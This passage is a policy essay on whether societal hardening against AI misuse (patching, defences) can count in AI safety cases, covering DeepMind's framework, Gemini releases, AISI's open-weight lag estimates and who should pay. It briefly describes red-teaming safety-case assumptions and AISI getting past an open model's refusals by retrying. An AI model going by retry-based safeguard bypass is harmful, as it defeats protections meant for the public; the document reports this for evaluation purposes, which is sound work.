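Shah and colleagues want a red team to attack the safety case itself by picking an assumption it depends on and looking for situations where that assumption fails. Their example is the assumption that classifiers will notice a user asking about one particular step in making a biological weapon. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team, so the developer can help the team by explaining how the safeguards work or by loosening them.

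The red team covers three routes to a dangerous capability: sending the model requests, retraining it through a service for customers, and bypassing the developer's services, for instance by stealing the weights. The test ends when the attacker gets the model's help, and Shah and colleagues propose no test of what happens next, such as whether an intruder with that help could shut down a power company. If a safety case relied on power companies being hardened, the red team would not test that assumption. Shah and colleagues say red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledge that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

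### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for a severe attack. One in ten gets past the safeguards, and one in five of those then succeeds:

100 × 10% × 20% = 2 successful attacks

Halving either percentage leaves one successful attack, so better safeguards and better defences are worth the same here. That changes if attackers have another model to turn to. Suppose half of them use another developer's model, which is equally capable and has no safeguards:

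| | Attacks using the guarded model | Attacks using the unguarded model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Half as many get past the safeguards | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Half as many succeed afterwards | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Hardening now prevents 5.5 attacks, and better safeguards prevent half an attack. But a safety case covers one developer's release, and the ten attacks using the other model would happen whether or not this developer released its model. Hardening therefore counts for only half an attack in this developer's safety case. A company that paid for hardening only to justify its own releases would spend far too little on it.

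The first calculation also shows how much hardening a release might need. If an average of two attacks succeed each year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 87%. Doubling the strength of society's defences would lower the average to one and save many lives over time, but the chance would still be 63%, far too high to justify the release. To bring it down to 1% while one in ten attackers gets past the safeguards, society would have to cut their success rate from 20% to 0.1%.

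Real attackers also differ in skill. Safeguards probably stop the least skilled, many of whom would have failed anyway, so halving the number who get past them may prevent fewer than half of the successful attacks.

### Where Google DeepMind's framework counts society's defences

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules for releasing models. Version 3.1, from 17 April, was the newest listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026. The rules are built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the increase in what someone can do because of AI help, and the definition gives no number for how much uplift or harm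 is enough.

Google DeepMind considers society's defences when it recommends how well to protect a model's weights. For a model at the critical cyber level, it recommends basic protection plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Governments might also want to steal such a model, but Google DeepMind thinks stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". It makes a similar argument about manipulation, citing "the viability of social defenses". For biological and chemical weapons, it accepts that defences can be hard to build, but it recommends the same level of protection because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

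Hardening is a poor thing to rely on when a model's weights are stolen, because once the thief has removed the safeguards, only society's defences remain. Google DeepMind also cites the potential of automated defence but offers no evidence that it works. The PaperCut attacks and the late notes on X suggest that defences can react too slowly. In Google DeepMind's favour, its recommendations are minimums that it says it may often exceed, and very strict security slows research.

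The rules for releasing a model are different. If a model has reached a critical level, its developers write a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind lists factors that the assessment could consider:

- how well the safeguards work
- how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do
- how widely the company will release the model
- whether comparable public models have weaker safeguards
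- how often related incidents have happened and how serious they were

Society's defences aren't on the list, but the list is open-ended, and they could count indirectly. For example, well-patched hospitals would make misuse less harmful and past incidents rarer. Comparing a model with others could reduce overall safety. Under that comparison, a new release adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly guarded, but in the illustration above, eleven attacks succeed in that situation instead of two.

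Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. The newsletter writer frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, thinks this version of the framework is an improvement but "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The company could therefore consider hardening in a release decision without outsiders learning how much weight it was given.

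### The Gemini releases

Google DeepMind used an inability argument to justify releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model was acceptable to deploy because it had reached none of the critical levels.

To judge the cyber risk, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much AI could reduce that cost. The company also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard security challenges, with at least ten attempts at each, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above the alert threshold, an early warning that a model may be approaching the critical level. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack, from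 scouting the network to a second break-in, so the company judged that it was below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

The company could sensibly account for hardening in these cost estimates. If defenders fix more flaws, each stage of an attack costs more, and the same model makes fewer attacks feasible. However, costs taken from past attacks reflect the defences of the time, so the company would have to update them as defences get better or worse.

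An inability argument may no longer be enough for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, according to the model card's safety summary, Google can't rule out that Argon has reached various thresholds. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind said that when it can't rule out a critical level, it applies safeguards accordingly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how well those safeguards cover cyber and weapons requests, how well they resist jailbreaks, and which trusted users get access. No heading in its misuse chapters mentions society's defences.

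Hardening influenced the order of release. Google gave Argon first to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program and will give them a version without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Other customers have to wait while Google adjusts the safeguards. This gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before the model is more widely available.

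### The adaptation period

A head start ends when other developers catch up. Society can prepare during the adaptation period, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. This period matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the model after release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of this period for cyber attacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

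The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks. In one, which requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders who react to the attack, so they measure what a model can do against an unguarded network.

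AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

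Open models may take longer to catch up next time. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match them as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart later tested the open-weight Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3 also helped to develop exploits, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

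### Are four to seven months enough?

Suppose defenders get a powerful new model on day 0 and spend 30 days searching their software with it. Developers then take 29 days to release the fixes, as curl did for its serious flaw in 2026. After that, owners install the fixes on half of the remaining machines every 30 days, the slower rate used earlier to compare attackers with defenders. This table shows how many machines would still be exposed when an equally capable open-weight model appears:

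| Lag | Days left for installing fixes | Unpatched machines | Unpatched if one owner in ten never installs fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 61 | 24% | 32% |
| 7 months | 151 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 months | 241 | 0.4% | 10% |

The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag therefore matters a lot to owners who patch slowly, but not to those who never patch. An American power company that took the full 70 days allowed by the grid standards would finish on day 129, just too late if the lag were four months.

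This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that defenders find every flaw that attackers will later look for. It also leaves out attackers who can find flaws by studying the fixes, without waiting for an equally capable open-weight model.

Rewriting software usually takes longer. Moving Bun to Rust and officially releasing the new version would just about fit into four months, but Bun is a single program with an excellent test suite. Argon's agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines for Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, and according to Help Net Security this code still has to pass audits, testing and review. Android's gains from memory-safe languages took six years. An adaptation period of a few months is long enough to search for flaws and install many of the fixes, but large rewrites have to start before the dangerous capability appears.

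AISI's estimate covers only cyber attacks, so it doesn't apply to biological ones. If the lag in biology were similar, it would still be shorter than the eleven months Moderna's vaccine took.

### Evidence that would let hardening count

If Google wanted to release a model with strong hacking abilities and cite power companies' defences in its safety case, it would need evidence on several points.

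To count hardening in a release decision, the company would have to identify the attacks that could cause severe harm and the systems they would hit. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in two versions of Chrome, which makes the browser safer but is little evidence about the security of a power station.

To count hardening in a release decision, a developer would need to know how many of the affected systems have the fixes installed. Argon, for example, found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, but Help Net Security notes that Google didn't say whether anyone had patched it.

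To test the defences, a red team could use the model without its safeguards to attack copies of a power company's network, some hardened and some not, with defenders on duty. The differences in success rate, time and cost would provide measurements to replace the made-up 20% in the illustration. Google DeepMind's newer challenges and AISI's simulated networks could be a starting point if someone added realistic defenders.

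To check that the defences will last, the team should repeat the test with a more capable model, because attackers may have one within months. The repeat test matters even more for an open-weight release, which the developer can't take back if the defences fail.

For hardening to count in a release decision, power companies would have to report break-ins and missing patches, and someone other than the developer should verify the results. Google DeepMind already provides for updating a safety case after incidents, but a developer can't monitor another company's network the way it monitors its own model.

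Even with all this evidence, developers would find it difficult to turn it into a decision. Shah and colleagues call safety cases for AI "extremely nascent" and say that developers lack a good method for turning stress-test results into a number that clearly settles whether to release a model. Until developers have better evidence, they should choose safeguards as if hardening had achieved nothing and treat any real improvement in society's defences as a margin for error.

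A developer that releases a model only to defenders has to show that they will use it to fix their systems and can keep it away from attackers. It doesn't have to show that society is already well defended, because the release is meant to produce the hardening.

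## Does hardening shift the risk of AI onto the public?

A developer could cite hardening in its safety case even though hospitals, utilities, volunteer programmers and taxpayers do or fund much of the work. Some critics object that AI companies leave other people to deal with dangers the companies created. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear the consequences of one's mistakes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, finds that the conditions for moral hazard exist in AI, because harm falls on users and the wider community while competition discourages developers from taking precautions.

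Hardening by itself reduces risk, since a hospital with secure software is safer no matter who paid for it. Hardening shifts risk onto the public only if AI developers respond by taking less care. It does shift costs onto the public when the people who pay for it are not the ones who made it necessary.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and, without hardening, prevents $50 million a year of expected harm to the public. The developer has to compensate victims for a tenth of any harm. Public money then pays for hardening, which makes attacks less likely to succeed:

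| | Harm the safeguard prevents | Developer's saving from the safeguard | Share of harm the developer must bear for the safeguard to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | $50 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Hardening halves attackers' success rate | $25 million | $2.5 million | 40% |
| Hardening cuts it by 90% | $5 million | $0.5 million | Never pays |

In the second row, the safeguard is still worth more to society than it costs, but the developer has even less reason to keep it, which is moral hazard. In the third row, dropping the safeguard would be sensible because the safeguard costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. A developer may therefore be justified in loosening its safeguards as society hardens, but only if the defences are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

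### Who is criticising what

Hardly anyone seems to have accused Google DeepMind's plan in particular of shifting risk onto the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the plan in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He thought a company like Google could plausibly harden everyone's defences against cyberattacks as one layer of protection, and gave it credit for trying. He also liked the discussion of societal readiness, but said "easier said than done" applied throughout. He accepted that Google isn't in a position to solve many of the problems it identifies.

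FFmpeg's developers criticised Google's bug reports, not the plan. Most other writers discuss the general approach of adapting society to AI. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises that approach, although it is about chatbot users rather than power companies. It accuses OpenAI's Sam Altman of deflecting blame for mental-health harms onto users, and compares this with treating climate change as a matter of responsible shopping.

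### Developers profit while others pay

Supporters of adaptation sometimes present this shift as an advantage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Somebody still has to bear the burden, and software maintainers already do. Niedermayer (2025), in *Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions*, suggested that FFmpeg adopt a rule that tools should reduce maintainers' workload, "not increase it". He also proposed responding more slowly to people who repeatedly send poor patches, which is one of the few ways volunteers can penalize them for the lost time.

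The best reply is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever one developer does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. By 2022 a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for about 10% of that sum. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3.

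Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Regulators can track the few developers with the most advanced models at any time. But a model needs a fixed level of ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

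This is a good argument that society must adapt, but it doesn't settle who should pay. If five developers are close behind one another, each can say that the other four would have released the capability anyway. All five would then avoid paying, although together they caused the whole cost.

To judge one developer's share, we would need to know how much sooner a capability spread because of its model. If a rival would have released an equally good model six months later, the first developer gave defenders six months less to prepare. That matters a great deal to a power company that needs five months to patch its systems, but less to one that needs five years to replace them.

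We would also need to know what each company contributes in return. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) proposes indicators for this, based on important steps for managing the risks of AI agents, and tries them on Microsoft's public documents. These documents are a reasonable starting point, but they only show what a company says it does and can't establish whether anyone is safer. A better record would include how many patches a company contributed, how many hours others spent reviewing them and how many machines now run them.

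### Adaptation as an excuse not to restrict models

A government that expects society to adapt has less reason to restrict a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer adaptation to strict controls. They argue that release restrictions target harm that hasn't happened yet, burden companies instead of the criminals responsible, and often bypass normal lawmaking. They expect these restrictions to expand, because enforcing them would require controlling open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

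*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) briefly mentions that a company might argue its models improve society's defences so much that they are safe on balance even if people misuse them. The paper's method for estimating uplift could account for hardening by lowering the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, or the estimated harm if it does. Evidence for those estimates would be hard to find.

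In Google DeepMind's defence, its plan presents hardening as only one of several layers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* likewise describes resilience as a backup for when a model's safeguards fail. For Bernardi and colleagues, restricting AI is like cutting carbon emissions, and adapting to AI is like preparing for a warmer climate. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. So adaptation can remain the smaller part of an effort, though the figure doesn't show whether it has weakened efforts to cut emissions.

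Toner supports short delays before dangerous capabilities become widely available, because they give defenders time to adapt, but opposes trying to contain them indefinitely. She concedes that the time may be too short. If AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". That scenario would be a good reason to restrict some models for longer, even if adaptation is usually better.

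In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google already relies on society's defences when it recommends how well to protect model weights. This supports the objection that hardening shifts risk onto the public. But Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, so in that case hardening came with a delay in wider release.

A reader of Mowshowitz's review on the forum LessWrong suspected that AI companies would ignore or amend their safety plans whenever the plans got in the way of building more capable models. Outsiders can test this by comparing successive versions of the plans. The strongest sign of moral hazard would be a company repeatedly loosening its safeguards while the success rate of real attacks stayed the same.

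### Protection that reaches some people first

Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with too little protection. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants "important but insufficient". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that society must build resilience fairly, which means considering where both the harms and the benefits of AI fall.

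The protection the company pays for can be thin. Google's $36 million for American cyber clinics works out to at most $29,000 for each hospital, school district or utility they support. The United States has about 13,000 school districts alone, and a health clinic in a poor country gets nothing from this programme.

Free tools and fixes to shared code reach far more people. When the maintainers of a widely used library repair a flaw, every program that adopts the new version benefits, in any country. Chrome updates itself for free, so a fix can reach a student in Lagos as quickly as a bank in London if both have computers that can still run the latest version. This reply is very strong for software that updates itself.

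Hardening gives much weaker protection for software that the owner has to update, and publishing a fix can even make some owners less safe. Suppose attackers have a one-in-five chance of discovering a flaw on their own. Once developers release a patch, attackers can study it and will almost certainly find the flaw. A company that patches within days is safer, but a small water utility that never patches is now almost certain to have a flaw that attackers know about. Attackers who can no longer break into large companies may also turn to small ones.

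The answer depends on how quickly organisations of different sizes and in different countries install fixes, and on how often attackers break into each group. If break-ins fell at large firms and rose at small ones, hardening would have moved some of the risk instead of removing it.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to organise such a comparison. It uses indicators to assess how vulnerable a society is to harm from advanced AI, how well it can cope with a shock and how well it can adapt. Two towns might run the same unpatched hospital software, but if only one hospital can switch to paper records and backup power, an attack would do much more harm in the other town. Counting patches would miss this difference. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that "societal resilience" is a controversial term. A national average could also hide towns that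 can't cope.

### Companies that sell the defence

Google sells both AI models and CodeMender to cloud customers, so part of its business could benefit if AI becomes more dangerous. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate threats, and perhaps less reason to prevent them. There is no evidence that Google has acted on these incentives.

Tools for finding and fixing flaws would be needed even if Google had never built a language model, because flaws such as buffer overflows are much older than AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and were freely available to both attackers and defenders. They think defenders gained more because they had better access to the systems under test. OSS-Fuzz is a good example of this.

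This is convincing for the tools themselves but less so for the choice of tools, because a company that sells AI will tend to recommend AI. All the examples in Google DeepMind's section on societal readiness are meant to be "AI-driven interventions". Toner's illustrative suggestions also include stockpiling protective equipment, training the staff of infrastructure companies and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. A utility with little money might be better off disconnecting old machines from the internet than buying an AI agent to patch them.

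To help settle the question, researchers could give one group of small utilities AI security tools and another group the same amount of money for ordinary measures, then have testers try to break into both. They could also work out how many attacks used models from the company selling the tools. The evidence so far is mixed. Google doubted that criminals had used Gemini to develop the first AI-built zero-day exploit it found, but it accused a Chinese scam network of using Gemini to defraud Americans.

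### The public was not asked

Shah and colleagues think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide how much harm counts as severe. But the public had no vote on whether to build the systems that make hardening urgent. Bernardi and colleagues want the people who assess a threat to consider the views of everyone with a stake in it.

Google's OSS-Fuzz lets maintainers refuse AI-written patches, which is a small form of consent. People usually have no such choice when a laboratory sequences their sewage or their hospital has to spend more on security.

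Many defences would be worth having even without AI misuse, which is the best answer to this objection. Sequencing wastewater would help to detect a natural pandemic, and repaired software also stops attackers who don't use AI. However, people may not consent to a measure just because it is useful. They may want early warning of an epidemic and still object to a system that tracks their contacts.

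Officials could estimate how much of a measure's cost AI has caused by subtracting what they would spend if nobody ever misused AI from what they would spend given the actual threat. If a city would pay $220,000 a year to sequence its sewage anyway, AI has shifted none of that cost. But if a hospital used to patch its software monthly and now needs staff on call every weekend because attackers build exploits in a day, AI has caused the extra wages. The public has the strongest claim to be consulted about, or compensated for, the costs that AI has caused.

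### Who should bear the cost?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for companies, governments and others to build resilience together. The 272 experts surveyed likewise assigned the main responsibility for most risks to developers and the bodies that govern them. Even if the work is shared, its cost could be divided in several ways.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital and causes $20 million of damage. The methods differ in who pays, when they pay, and whether careful developers do better than careless ones:

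| Method | Who pays | When | Does it reward careful developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer, if victims can prove their case | After the harm | Yes |
| Levy | Every developer it covers | Before | Only if safer developers pay less |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Premiums before, payouts after | Yes, if insurers can judge the risk |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Before | No |
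| Defender-first release | The developer, through delayed sales | Before | No |

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should hold developers liable for harm from especially dangerous AI even if they weren't negligent. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is the closest existing law to this. It covers software, including AI systems, sold after 9 December 2026, and makers remain fully liable even if a third party contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, so an injured patient could sue and the hospital couldn't. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let victims sue over defective AI systems.

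The main weakness of suing developers is proof, since a hospital may never learn which model a criminal used against it. The developer of a downloaded model may also be abroad or have no money. A large enough disaster could cost more than any company owns, so the threat of being sued would be too weak. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where something much worse could have happened.

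Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government. He was thinking of people who lose their jobs, but the same levy could pay for hardening. Every $10 billion of revenue would raise $300 million, 24 times the $12.5 million that seven companies and groups granted to open-source security in March 2026. No country appears to fund hardening this way. The United States does something similar for vaccines, taxing each dose to compensate people injured by them.

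A levy on all AI developers removes the need to prove which one caused the harm. But a flat rate charges careful and careless developers alike, and a model that people can download for free earns little revenue to tax. Money raised in one country would also do little for a hospital in another unless the government that collected it spent it abroad.

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance for developers. Insurers that charged more for poorly guarded models would give developers a reason to improve them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar system for American nuclear operators, who must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. No comparable duty seems to apply to AI developers.

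Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few records of severe harm from AI. They also tend to avoid covering the largest losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has told its members to exclude the most disruptive state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies. The nuclear law caps what operators owe, leaving victims or the government to bear the rest. The experts in the 2026 survey gave each of the 24 risks they assessed more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. If the experts are even close to right, private insurers couldn't cover such losses without government support.

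Eli Noam of Columbia University calls AI resiliency a "public responsibility" in *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025). Bernardi and colleagues want governments to help fund it alongside philanthropists and private companies. In its 2021 infrastructure law, Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, or about $11,000 for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments if split evenly.

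Taxpayers can fund work that no company would profit from, but a government that always pays gives developers no reason to reduce the danger. Governments may also fail to fund the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this approach, call the American record "underwhelming". They explain that resilience needs many agencies and levels of government to act together, whereas a president can restrict a company by decree.

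Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to adapt, and Google and Anthropic have both given powerful models to defenders first. No law appears to require this. A developer that does it gives up some early sales, a rare case of the developer bearing part of the cost before any harm occurs.

The period is short, because open-weight models are only months behind in hacking ability. The developer also chooses who counts as a defender. In the example, early access would help the hospital only if it were on the list and had staff who could use the model, or if someone on the list fixed the hospital's software.

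Public money is best for hardening measures that would be worth buying even without AI, such as outbreak detection. A levy on all developers fits the extra cost that AI attackers impose, which nobody can trace to one company. Liability fits cases where a developer drops a safeguard still worth more than it costs. It would work better if developers had to record such decisions and their reasons, because otherwise a victim couldn't show that the safeguard had ever existed.
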